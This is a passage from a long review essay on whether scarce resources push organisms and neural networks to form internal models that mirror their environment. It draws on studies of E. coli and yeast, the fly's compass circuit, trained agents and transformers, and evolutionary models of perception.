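In organisms, researchers have found internal links that follow the usual order of events. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* warms up when an animal swallows it, and runs out of oxygen somewhat later, as it moves into the gut. If warmth prompted it to prepare for the lack of oxygen, it would be ready in time. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, set out to show that such preparation can evolve and that *E. coli* has it.

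The study began with simulated cells, each with a network of genes and proteins. A cell could gather food only while it was making a particular protein. This protein took a lot of energy to make, so cells did better if they made it only when food was available. In one of nine environments, food became abundant shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. To anticipate the food, a cell had to compute an exclusive-or of the signals and then wait. Cells that anticipated the food evolved in every environment, though not in every run.

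The fittest network for the exclusive-or had 31 links. The researchers removed links one at a time until removing any more would have greatly reduced fitness, which left only 11. The network had evolved this much redundancy even though the cells used energy to express and maintain its components. The last improvement came when a gene was duplicated and the copy took on its own role, so evolution reached the best design by copying a part instead of using one part for several roles. The energy use may have been too small to affect the result, which the researchers could have checked by increasing it.

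In real bacteria, they measured how gene activity across the genome changed when they warmed the cells from 25°C to 37°C, and separately when they removed the oxygen. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.39. The response to losing oxygen had a correlation of only −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to salt stress, so the overlap with warming was not just a general stress response. Warming turned down the genes for respiration with oxygen even though the water had plenty of oxygen, and losing oxygen turned on genes that protect against heat.

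Warmth and a lack of oxygen might go together inside the cell for some unavoidable chemical reason. To rule this out, the researchers grew bacteria in a world with the opposite pattern. Oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did, and fell 40 minutes after the temperature fell. The link was now harmful, because warmth made the cells shut down oxygen respiration just before they needed it. Within a hundred generations, growth in warm water with oxygen was more than 50% faster. The response to warmth had also become much less like the response to losing oxygen:

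| Time after warming | Correlation in the original strain | Correlation in the evolved strain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 44 minutes | 0.39 | 0.06 |

This is good evidence that the link is not a chemical necessity for the cell. Some of the faster growth may reflect adaptation to the laboratory, since the comparison was with the original strain and not with bacteria that had evolved under the natural order. But the evolved strain had its greatest advantage just after the oxygen rose, which is when breaking the link should help most. The researchers concede that the original link might reflect something in the bacteria's natural surroundings other than the journey into the gut.

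The cell links two responses, just as its environment links two events. This is a simple form of mirroring, but not the kind Thornton predicted, in which one situation contains others. The cell resembles the one in the enzyme example that lives in only one season and responds partly to temperature. Reversing the seasons favoured cells with a weaker link between the two responses.

### What the link costs

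As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, reported that lactose partly switched on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose did not switch on the lactose genes. In the experiments, which Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes in detail, lactose switched on the maltose genes to a little over a third of their full response on average. Bacteria that had grown on lactose then grew slightly better on maltose than bacteria that had not. Growing on maltose first did not help with lactose, and neither galactose nor sucrose could replace lactose as the first sugar.

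Mitchell also examined three lines of bacteria that had lived on lactose alone for 500 generations. In all three, lactose had much less effect on the maltose genes than before, although the cells could still digest maltose and those genes still responded to it. He argues that preparing for maltose uses energy, so selection removes this link between lactose and the maltose genes once maltose stops arriving.

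A mathematical model in the thesis specifies when such a link is worth having. Let p be the probability that the second event follows the first, B the benefit of being prepared for it, and η the cost of preparation per hour. If the second event arrives, the cell has prepared Δt hours early. If it doesn't, the cell has wasted t₁ hours, the whole duration of the first event. The net advantage of preparing is then

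ΔF = p(B − ηΔt) − (1 − p)ηt₁

Suppose B is 0.10, and both Δt and t₁ are three hours. If the burden of making the proteins is 0.02 per hour, preparing is worthwhile when maltose follows lactose more than 60% of the time. At 0.03 the threshold rises to 90%, and at 0.04 preparing is never worthwhile. In this model, scarcity should therefore lead a cell to mirror less of the order of events, because a cell for which proteins are a greater burden should prepare less or wait until the maltose arrives.

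The link does not save any parts either. The cell keeps its separate means of detecting maltose, although the lactose signal now starts both responses, which resembles trigger reuse. The cell gains time but needs an extra connection. Mitchell tested the model by artificially switching on the lactose genes before adding lactose, and the predicted growth fitted the measurements well. He could not test it for maltose in the gut, where nobody has measured the burdens and benefits, so he estimated their ratio from the observed strength of the response.

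Yeast shows a similar pattern. In winemaking, yeast cells endure heat and alcohol before they switch to respiration, which produces harmful forms of oxygen. Mitchell found that mild heat followed by mild alcohol made cells about 58 times more likely to survive severe oxidative stress. Salt stress, which does not normally precede oxidative stress, gave almost no protection. He identified 300 genes that both heat and oxidative stress switched on, and tested 29 strains that each lacked one of them. About two-thirds of these strains were more sensitive to oxidative stress, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. These deletions show that many of the genes that heat switches on are useful only later.

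Evolution doesn't always produce such a link when the environment rewards one. In another experiment, Mitchell gave *E. coli* maltose and then a heat shock every day. After three months the bacteria were more resistant to heat but did not respond to maltose as a warning. Constant heat resistance may have been easier to evolve, and once the bacteria had it, using maltose to predict the shock may no longer have been worthwhile. This is one negative result under one set of conditions, but it illustrates why Thornton's prediction must assume that the process can find the design.

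Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, applied the idea of adaptive prediction to disease-causing microbes. Some of these microbes may start to take up iron while it is still abundant because they are about to enter a place where it is scarce. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* (2015) found that yeast can use a falling level of its preferred nutrient as a sign that the nutrient will run out, and that preparing early has costs as well as benefits.

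Evolution may not need to build in each relation separately. In *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure of a changing environment*, Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021) modelled a common arrangement in which the end product of a chemical pathway slows its own production. With a simple extension, a model cell could learn statistical features of its surroundings during its lifetime. A cell with few parts could thus come to reflect regularities that its ancestors never met, though this result is so far theoretical.

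None of these organism studies varied the amount of energy, protein or genetic material available to the cells. They show that internal relations can follow external ones, and that selection can weaken those internal relations when the environment changes. To find out whether scarcity matters, researchers could repeat the reversed-oxygen experiment with rich and poor food, or evolve bacteria in which the unused response takes more resources.

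### The fly's compass

The fruit fly has one of the clearest internal models in any small brain. Its compass neurons form a ring, with a bump of high activity somewhere along it. The bump moves around the ring when the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops. Neighbouring positions on the ring correspond to neighbouring headings. The bump continues to follow the fly's turns in darkness, when the fly cannot see its surroundings and so could not rely on sensing them again, as Brooks advised.

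Until recently, theorists thought that such a ring needed many neurons to work accurately. With only a few, they expected the bump to drift towards certain headings, ignore slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, looked for these faults in flies that walked in darkness on an air-supported ball with their heads held still. They found no sign of these faults in the flies that performed best. The bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds while the fly stood still.

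They then worked out how a small network could do this. In their model, N neurons have preferred headings spread evenly around a circle. The connection between neurons j and k, with preferred headings θⱼ and θₖ, has the strength

W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

J_I is negative and inhibits all the neurons equally. J_E makes neurons with similar headings excite each other and neurons with opposite headings inhibit each other, so the pattern of connections copies the geometry of headings. With six neurons and J_E = 4, the J_E term is 2 between immediate neighbours and −4 between opposites.

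For most values of J_E, the network behaves as theorists expected. With six neurons, the bump settles at one of six headings, 60° apart. But in a network of N neurons, there are N − 3 values of J_E at which the bump can rest at any heading and moves smoothly with every turn. For six neurons, these values are 2.4, 4 and 12. At each of them, the number of active neurons stays constant because as the turning bump activates a neuron on one side, a neuron on the other side stops firing. Such a network needs only four neurons, far fewer than most theories had assumed.

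But a small network has to be tuned much more precisely. The permitted error in J_E grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so at J_E = 4 a network of twelve neurons tolerates twice the error of a network of six. Resistance to noise also grows in proportion to size. A badly tuned small network keeps a coarser copy of the fly's heading and fails to keep it up to date, because a slow turn may not move the bump out of its resting place. This resembles the museum guard with too little memory to track groups of three visitors.

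The circuit is therefore strong evidence of mirroring but gives no reason to think that scarcity produced it. A shortage of neurons makes the ring harder to maintain. Mammals have far more neurons, and they also have cells that track heading. Recordings suggest that the combined activity of these cells moves around a ring too, although nobody has measured how the cells connect. The most likely common cause is the task, since headings form a circle for every animal that turns. Noorman and colleagues add that other insects seem to have similarly few neurons, even bees, which are considered better navigators than flies. They don't know whether the fly relies on the precise tuning that their model requires, because the real neurons may have other properties that keep the bump in place.

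A fly can also correct errors in its compass. *Combining Sampling Methods with Attractor Dynamics in Spiking Models of Head-Direction Systems* (2025) notes that noise makes the bump drift and that a visual landmark can return it to the right position. The fly learns how the bump should line up with the scene around it. With regular corrections, a small and somewhat inaccurate ring may be good enough, which would let the fly save neurons by relying partly on its surroundings.

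## What do trained neural networks build when resources are scarce?

Researchers who train artificial neural networks can take away the kind of help the fly gets from looking around, shorten a network's memory, penalise its activity or change its size. Thornton's argument is about a shortage of internal parts, so an experiment that withholds something else may explain why an agent forms an internal model but not how its parts are arranged.

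### Agents that see only some of the time

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) limited how often an agent could observe its surroundings. The agent had two networks. One, the policy, chose actions, and the other used the previous observation and action to invent a new observation. At each step the policy received the real observation with probability p and the invented one otherwise, with no sign of which it was. Training rewarded both networks only for success at the task, not for accurate predictions.

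In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole that hung from a cart and then balance it. It succeeded even when it saw only 10% of the real observations, and with 5% it succeeded about half the time. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers used it as a simulator, training new policies entirely on its output and then testing them on the original task. This worked best with networks from agents that had seen only 3–5% of the real observations. When agents saw a large share of the real observations, they could manage without predictions, and the second network never learned to make them.

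Even the useful models were accurate only in parts. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a tilt, so a policy trained on it could swing up the real pole but balanced it only briefly. Balancing needs little precision from a model. For a simplified version of that task, the researchers showed that a policy designed for randomly chosen, incorrect equations often works on the real cart. Swinging up is harder, and the model mostly captured that part. In another task, an agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid. A typical model reliably predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left, which was enough for the agent to do well.

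Hiding observations makes a task representation-hungry, because the agent has to respond to things it cannot currently sense. The experiment is good evidence that missing input can lead an agent to build an internal model even when prediction isn't rewarded. But hiding more observations doesn't always produce a more useful model. In a car-racing game, the researchers gave a simple controller only the features inside the second network. On average, it drove best with features from agents that had seen about 40% of the frames. Agents that saw far fewer frames lost track of the road, and their features were less useful.

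In the same study's cart task, a 120-unit model that had formed under hidden observations produced better policies than a model of the same size explicitly trained to predict. The advantage disappeared when the explicitly trained model was ten times wider. A plausible reason is that a small network trained to predict everything uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect the task. If so, leaving out irrelevant parts of the environment matters more when capacity is limited.

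On the grid, a model with 1,201 adjustable numbers reliably did better than one with 10,650. But Freeman and colleagues had built reuse into the smaller model by making it a convolutional network, which applies the same few connection strengths at every position in its field of view. This reuse fits the environment because an apple looks the same wherever it is. The result shows that suitable reuse helps, but it doesn't show that a small network will discover it.

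### Maps in agents without vision

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without vision to navigate digital copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movements and had to reach a point such as "five metres north and two metres west of the start". Each had an LSTM as its memory. Training rewarded the agents for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in the design specifically favoured building maps.

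In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their path efficiency averaged 63%, where 100% means the agent always takes the shortest route and a failure counts as zero. For comparison, the researchers tested a simple rule-based agent that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can continue. Even when it was always told the better direction to follow each wall, its efficiency was only 46%.

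The agents depended on a long memory. When the researchers let the memory cover only the latest step, almost every attempt failed. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The experiment limited how far back the memory reached but did not limit how many units held it.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers waited until one agent had reached the goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent starting the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first. The transplanted memory accounted for about 13 percentage points of this gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than the first agents, partly because the test left out journeys on which the first agent had failed.

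The second agents took shortcuts through places the first had never visited, and the memory was just as useful for the journey back. A memorised list of turns would not explain this. The researchers also trained a separate network to use the memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area marked on both it and the real plan by the area marked on at least one of them. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent on the same path. So the memory held information about the layout, but the plans were rough, and the separate network may have filled in some parts based on how houses are usually laid out.

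The memory preserved some things better than others. A network used to recover the agent's past positions from the memory did worse on detours, which rarely matter once the agent has found a better way. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough to tell with 96% accuracy whether the agent had just hit something, although it had no collision sensor. The agents had in effect learned to detect collisions from forward steps that moved them less than they should.

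When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes there and failed completely everywhere else. It did not need to work out a layout during each journey. As with the evolved circuits that faced alternating goals, the variety of tasks affected what the agent had to represent.

The evidence for maps was also weaker in agents with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory gave a slightly worse floor plan than an untrained agent's by the overlap score (40.1% versus 42.9%), but a better one by a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% versus 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues concluded that this didn't settle whether sighted agents have such maps. The comparison with blind agents is loose, because the sighted agent had a different network and different training houses. Still, the weaker evidence fits Brooks's advice to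 rely on sensing instead of memory.

### A price on activity

An agent may also use up resources by running the parts it has. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) combined two limits on nerve cells: their firing rates cannot fall below zero, and firing uses energy. It argued, from theory and experiments, that these limits lead single units to respond to single factors, meaning features of the environment that vary separately.

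A small example shows why. Suppose a network with two units has to keep track of how warm and how bright a room is, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Let w be the warmth and b the brightness. The network can give each factor its own unit, or one unit can respond to their sum and the other to their difference:

Separate: w + 1 and b + 1

Mixed: (w + b)/√2 + √2 and (w − b)/√2 + √2

The constants at the end keep activity from going below zero, and dividing by √2 makes the two codes equally sensitive to changes in the room. Both codes contain the same information. Energy here is the average squared activity, summed over both units. If activity could be negative, the network could drop the constants, and both codes would use the same energy. But the sum and difference reach more extreme values than either factor alone, so the mixed code needs larger constants. If the room is always at an extreme of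 both scales, and all four combinations are equally common, the separate code uses 4 units of energy and the mixed code uses 6.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) refined the condition under which factors separate. One might expect it to be statistical independence, but what matters is whether extreme values of the factors occur in every combination. The same two codes illustrate the difference:

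| What happens in the room | Energy, separate code | Energy, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| All four extreme combinations, equally often | 4 | 6 |
| All four extreme combinations, but warm rooms are bright and cold rooms dark 80% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| Only one factor is extreme at a time, and the other is 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, the factors are strongly correlated, but the separate code still uses fewer resources. In the third row, the factors are uncorrelated, but the mixed code uses fewer resources because the sum and the difference reach less extreme values, so smaller constants are enough.

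The soldier meets tanks and infantry in every combination, so this theory favours one unit to detect tanks and another to detect infantry. His behaviours could share these detectors. In the simulations by Clune and colleagues, the patterns on the two sides of the retina also appeared in every combination.

But a penalty on energy use doesn't necessarily keep the number of units small. If energy is measured as squared activity, two units that each carry half of a signal use less than one unit that carries all of it, since ¼ + ¼ is less than 1. Unless there is also a penalty on the extra connections, the network can do better with several tank units. The theory also describes the best arrangement, which training may not find.

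### Separate beliefs inside transformers

Transformers can separate the parts of their environment even without such a penalty. As background, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied a transformer that predicts symbols from a source with three hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update all three after every symbol. The three probabilities add up to one, so the observer's belief at any moment is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. A linear projection of the transformer's activity reproduced this fractal, although the transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol. Like the museum guard's causal states, these beliefs contain what a good predictor has to remember, so finding them is not evidence that the network's resources were scarce.

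Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used sources with several parts. Suppose a source has two parts with three hidden states each. An observer can keep one list of probabilities for all nine combinations, which has eight free values because the total must be one. Or the observer can keep a separate list for each part, with two free values in each, or four in all. If the parts are independent given the symbols so far, the separate lists lose nothing. For N parts of this size, the number of dimensions needed is:

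Combined list: 3^N − 1

Separate lists: 2N

The source in the experiment had five parts, so the combined list needed 242 dimensions and the separate lists needed 10. At each step, the source merged the outputs of all five parts into one of 432 symbols, and nothing about a symbol showed that it combined several outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity, whereas the combined list would have needed about 135. The dimensions for different parts were close to perpendicular, so activity could change along one part's dimensions with little effect on the others.

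A shortage of width isn't necessary for this kind of mirroring. This transformer was only 120 units wide, too narrow for all 242 dimensions, but Shai and colleagues also trained transformers up to 480 units wide, and these still used the separate form. Training didn't include weight decay, a common penalty on strong connections, so there was no explicit penalty for using resources either.

The researchers then randomly replaced some of the symbols. An observer who can't tell which symbols are random ends up with beliefs about each part that depend on its beliefs about the others, so listing the beliefs about each part separately loses information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They used more only later, as further training rewarded more accurate predictions. A representation with separate parts thus seems easier to learn first.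 In Clark and Thornton's terms, this may be because each part affects the frequencies of the symbols, which a learner can pick up before it learns how the parts relate.

Older types of network showed some effect of size:

| Network | Width | Dimensions for 95% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| Simple recurrent network | 32 | About 10 |
| Simple recurrent network | 64 | About 16 |

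The wider recurrent network was further from the ideal of ten, and LSTMs departed from it even at a width of 32. But a recurrent network with 256 units, enough to hold the combined list, was still much closer to the separate form than to the combined one. Extra width seems to make the separation less strict in these networks without removing it.

### Parts that influence each other

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to sources whose parts affect each other. Suppose two people talk on the phone, and what each says depends on their own mood and on what the other has just said. The paper proves that someone who hears both sides can keep a separate belief about each mood throughout the conversation, provided the two beliefs start out uncorrelated.

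They trained a transformer on a pair of simulated agents that interact in this way, and a linear probe recovered the transformer's beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, its prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the transformer uses the separate beliefs, though the intervention worked better for some sources than for others.

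Keeping separate lists saves more dimensions when there are more agents. When five agents pass messages around a circle, the combined list needs 59,048 dimensions and the separate lists need 40. For three, four and five agents, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformers' activity differed by at most one from the number the separate lists need.

Hiding part of the data removed much of this advantage. Someone who hears only one side of a phone call and notices a curt reply can't tell whether the speaker is in a bad mood or the other person was rude. The listener's beliefs about the two people then depend on each other, so keeping them in separate lists loses information. In one group of simulated sources, an ideal observer needs 8 dimensions if it can see everything, but about 22 if it can't see one agent's actions. The trained transformers' average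 rose from 16 dimensions to 27. In the cart experiment, hiding observations gave the agents a reason to form a model, but here it made the network's internal structure match the separate parts of its environment less closely.

### Many features in few units

A network with too few units can also use each unit for several features at once, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the soldier has only two units for three features, and represents each feature by a pattern of activity over both:

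| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1 | 0 |
| Infantry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Artillery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by that feature's number for the unit in the table, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only a tank is present, the sum is 1 for tanks and −0.5 for each of the others, which becomes zero, so the network identifies the tank correctly. But if tanks and infantry appear together, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two features gets a result of only 0.5.

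Superposition therefore works well if few features are present at the same time. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates that, when only a few features are active at once, the number that can fit grows exponentially with the number of units divided by the number of active features. If some number of units can hold a thousand features, twice as many units can hold roughly a million.

Packing features in this way uses few units, but it leaves no unit that detects only tanks or only infantry. The second unit in the table responds to both infantry and artillery, so disabling it would affect the detection of both. An experimenter who disabled units one at a time might conclude that the soldier has no separate detectors and that his behaviours depend on each other in a disorderly way. Yet each feature has its own pattern across the units, and freezing and fleeing could both depend on the tank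 pattern. An intervention would have to change that pattern across both units, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with beliefs. They acknowledge that their count of dimensions cannot show how many features are in superposition.

In both the packing example and the energy example, features that rarely occur together can share units with little harm, while features that often occur together interfere with each other or need more energy when a network mixes them. Tanks and infantry occur together in an ambush, so a network with room for only a few dedicated units would do better to keep them apart and mix features that never occur together. This may also help explain the transformers' nearly perpendicular dimensions, since all five parts of the source were active at every step.

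But a shortage of width doesn't always favour detecting the elements first. *The Ball and the Box* shows that in one limiting case, where very few features are active relative to the number of units, computing a combination such as "tank and infantry" directly takes no more width than recovering the elements. The network could then detect ambushes without first forming a tank detector.

It is less certain that training produces such designs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses hand-built networks that compute with packed features, but none of the results it covers guarantees that gradient training will produce them. It also points out that limits on what one layer can hold don't simply add up to a limit for the whole network. Since several layers can carry the same feature, the number of units alone may be a poor measure of how scarce a network's resources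 are.

### Correct outputs from duplicated parts

Networks can also produce the right output without sharing parts in an orderly way. The orbit network, for example, predicted positions almost perfectly but had no usable law of force. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined simpler networks, each of which draws a single picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. Each internal unit also has a value at every position, so the researchers could display each unit as a picture and see how the network put the result together.

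Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolution experiment that did not aim at one fixed picture. They began small and gained units and connections over many generations. The researchers then used ordinary gradient training to make other networks produce exactly the same pictures, including a skull. The evolved and trained networks had very different internal structures.

Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks' structure as fractured and entangled. It is fractured when separate parts do the same job in different contexts, as in a soldier who has one tank detector for freezing and another for fleeing. It is entangled when changing one feature also changes an unrelated one. In their example, the units that control hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. The evolved networks largely avoided both faults and came closer to a "unified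 factored representation", in which each regularity has a single part that represents it wherever it occurs, and independent features stay separate. Such a representation resembles what Thornton expected from agents with scarce resources.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a reason why ordinary training would not produce this structure. Networks with unified representations are rare among all the networks that solve a problem. Bullinaria's randomly drawn networks for the four lamps showed something similar. If nothing in training favors the rare networks, it will usually produce another kind. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) therefore proposes an additional training goal meant to produce unified representations.

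This evidence against automatic reuse has limits too. Drawing one picture is a tiny task, and Kumar and colleagues, who present their case as a position paper, do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured networks. The comparison also changes several things at once. The Picbreeder networks started with few units, so new features had to build on what was already there, much as the Avida programs built on existing instructions. This early scarcity might have encouraged reuse, but so might the absence of a fixed target or the many intermediate pictures.

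The results for transformers may not contradict this evidence, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Counting dimensions shows whether a network represents the parts of its environment separately, but not how many copies of each belief it has. Two groups of units that carry exactly the same belief always rise and fall together, so the second group adds no dimensions. A transformer with five copies of each belief could have the same ten dimensions as a transformer with one. An intervention on a belief may likewise change all the copies at once. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained might therefore have separate beliefs but compute them in a fractured way.

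The tasks also differ. The five-part source produces a vast number of sequences, and a transformer that learns each part separately can handle combinations that were not in its training data. A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new combination, so if the picture is a symmetrical skull, it can learn the two halves separately, without using the symmetry, and still get every pixel right.

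### Are large networks short of anything?

A network may have far too little room for one way of representing its environment and plenty for another. If the environment has nine independent parts with three states each, a list of probabilities for every combination needs 19,682 dimensions, more than a network 10,000 units wide can provide, while separate lists for each part need only 18 in total. For this reason, Shai and colleagues expect the largest language models to face extreme pressure to represent the parts of their environment separately. Even a very large network is short of resources in this sense, because the number of combinations grows much faster than any network can.

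The units needed for duplicate parts add up instead of multiplying. If each dimension took one unit, ten copies of the separate lists would occupy only 180 of the 10,000 units, so limited size puts little pressure on a network to remove them. The saving Thornton described, from letting freezing and fleeing use the same tank detector, comes from removing a duplicate. Large networks are thus probably under strong pressure to represent elements separately but much weaker pressure to represent each one only once.

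Training can still discourage private copies. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared connection strengths. Suppose freezing and fleeing each need a tank signal of strength 1, and the signal a detector delivers is the strength of its incoming connection times that of its outgoing one. Two private detectors with all connections at 1 have a penalty of 4. A shared detector with an incoming connection of 1.19 and two outgoing connections of 0.84 delivers the same signals with a penalty of about 2.83. The penalty favours sharing here even if the network has thousands of unused units.

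But weight decay does not minimise the number of parts. Suppose a second detector also serves both behaviours, and each detector passes on half of the signal. If all their connections are weaker by a factor of √2, the total penalty is still about 2.83. Weight decay therefore discourages a separate detector for each behaviour, but not duplicates that all behaviours share. A penalty on the absolute strengths of connections, instead of their squares, would discourage both. One could train simulated soldiers with networks of several widths, using no penalty, weight decay or the absolute-strength penalty, and measure the index of sharing each time. If sharing increased with the penalty but hardly changed with the width, the penalty on connections would matter more than the size of the network.

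## When do limits lead agents away from copying their environment?

Besides reusing parts, an agent might save resources by perceiving only how good or bad a situation is, ignoring differences that don't affect its prospects, or leaving marks in its surroundings so that it has less to remember. It might also get by with a simple strategy whose structure is largely unrelated to the environment's.

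### Perception tuned to payoff

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) uses an evolutionary game to test whether selection favours accurate senses. Two agents take turns choosing from three territories, each containing between 1 and 100 units of a resource, such as water. The payoff is highest at 50 units and falls along a bell curve on either side, so too much water is as bad as too little. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

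Three strategies compete. The accurate strategy perceives the exact amount. The order-preserving strategy has only three percepts (internal signals), each covering an unbroken range of amounts, such as low, middle and high. This mapping is a homomorphism because it merges amounts but keeps their order. The payoff-tuned strategy also has three percepts, but they correspond to good, middling and bad territories. "Bad" covers both very small and very large amounts, so the order is lost.

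Agents pay for information. If c is the price of perceiving one bit, q the number of percepts and n the number of bits used to store how good each percept is, an agent pays

3c · log₂ q + (c/10) · q · n

The accurate agent has 100 percepts and pays about 86c, while each of the others pays about 5c. The table shows average payoffs against an accurate opponent, after subtracting these costs:

| Cost to the accurate agent, as a share of its payoff | Accurate | Order-preserving | Payoff-tuned |
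|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.4 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| 1% | 62.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 57.7 | 60.4 |

Accurate perception took over the population when it used up less than about 4.3% of its payoff, and payoff-tuned perception took over above that. The order-preserving strategy died out whenever the payoff-tuned one was present. These two strategies used up the same amount of payoff, so comparing them shows most clearly what a capacity limit does. An agent with only three percepts does better if they distinguish payoffs than if they preserve the order of amounts. *The Interface Theory of Perception* later made the general claim by comparing accurate and payoff-tuned perceptions of equal complexity.

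More complex environments also favoured the payoff-tuned strategy. With 30 territories, it won once accurate perception used up more than 2.8% of its payoff, and with 30 resources in each territory, the threshold fell to 0.5%. But Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction.

The cost assumptions also put accurate perception at a disadvantage. More than three-quarters of the accurate agent's cost comes from remembering a separate payoff for each of the 100 amounts. An agent that could calculate the payoffs from a bell curve would need to store only the curve's centre and width. If the calculation were free, the agent's total cost would fall to about 21c, and accurate perception could survive at a cost per bit about five times as high.

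Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, published the objection that the winning strategy also represents something accurately, namely payoffs. Hoffman replied in the blog's *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that percepts are good enough to beat competitors but do not accurately represent payoffs either. Thornton's argument doesn't depend on who is right, since "a territory with a good amount of water" can be an external trigger either way.

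Prakash, Stephens and colleagues later proved a more general theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020). The theorem compares an agent that estimates the true state of the world and acts on that estimate with an agent that maximises its expected payoff. The payoff-maximising agent does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts.

A choice between two berry patches shows how this can happen. Edible berries are worth 5, poisonous ones −10, and a bare patch 0:

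| Patch | What the agent's senses suggest | Most likely state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% edible, 40% poisonous | Edible | −1 |
| B | 60% bare, 40% edible | Bare | 2 |

An agent that acts on the most likely state goes to patch A, while an agent that maximises expected payoff goes to patch B. The first agent goes wrong by acting on a single guess. If it kept all the probabilities, which describe the patches and not the payoffs, it would also choose B. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with one goal can succeed by learning what each sensory reading is worth, without working out what caused it, but not that an agent does better by ignoring its environment.

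### When one sense serves several goals

A percept tuned to payoff is hard to use for anything else. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva recounts Anderson's 2015 argument about animals that regulate their own condition. Suppose a lizard does best at 30° and perceives temperature only by how bad it is. It has the same percept at 20° and at 40°, so it can't tell whether to look for sun or shade. To choose correctly, it needs a percept that preserves the order of temperatures.

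Combining information creates a similar need. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* gives a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's argument, which Martínez thinks works only if agents get their information in an extremely impoverished way. Suppose an animal gets its water from two pools and does best with 50 units in total. If it looks at the first pool alone, 10 units and 90 units are equally far from the ideal, so a payoff-tuned percept merges them. But if the second pool holds 40 units, 10 in the first gives the ideal total of 50, while 90 gives 130. An agent that combines the two sources therefore has to keep track of the amounts to work out the payoff.

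Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated organisms that had several tasks but only one fixed way of perceiving the world. According to Dalla Riva's summary, the fittest organisms were those with accurate perception, but the study offered no proof. Dalla Riva supplies one. For two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, let f(w) be the payoff of state w in a given task. The average squared difference between their payoffs, over all the tasks the agent faces, is

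σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

Merging the two states makes the agent worse at predicting payoffs if this quantity is positive, but not if it is zero. Adding tasks can make new distinctions matter, but it can never make old ones stop mattering.

For example, an animal might use the same sense of water for drinking and for bathing:

| Amount of water | Payoff for drinking | Payoff for bathing |
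|---|---|---|
| Little | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 5 |
| A lot | 0 | 10 |

If the animal only drinks, it loses nothing by merging "little" and "a lot". If it also bathes, it does best to keep all three amounts apart, but with only two percepts it has to merge some of them. Suppose the three amounts are equally common and p is the share of decisions that concern bathing. Merging "little" with "a lot" then causes a loss proportional to 100p, while merging "medium" with either neighbour causes a loss proportional to 100 − 75p. Merging "medium" with a neighbour preserves the order, but it is the better option only if bathing makes up more than 57% of decisions. Having several goals makes accuracy more valuable, but an agent with a strict limit may still do best to distort the order.

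A changing environment can have much the same effect as having several goals. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues argue that Hoffman's model leaves out such changes, and that adding them makes it predict greater success for organisms whose perception is at least partly accurate.

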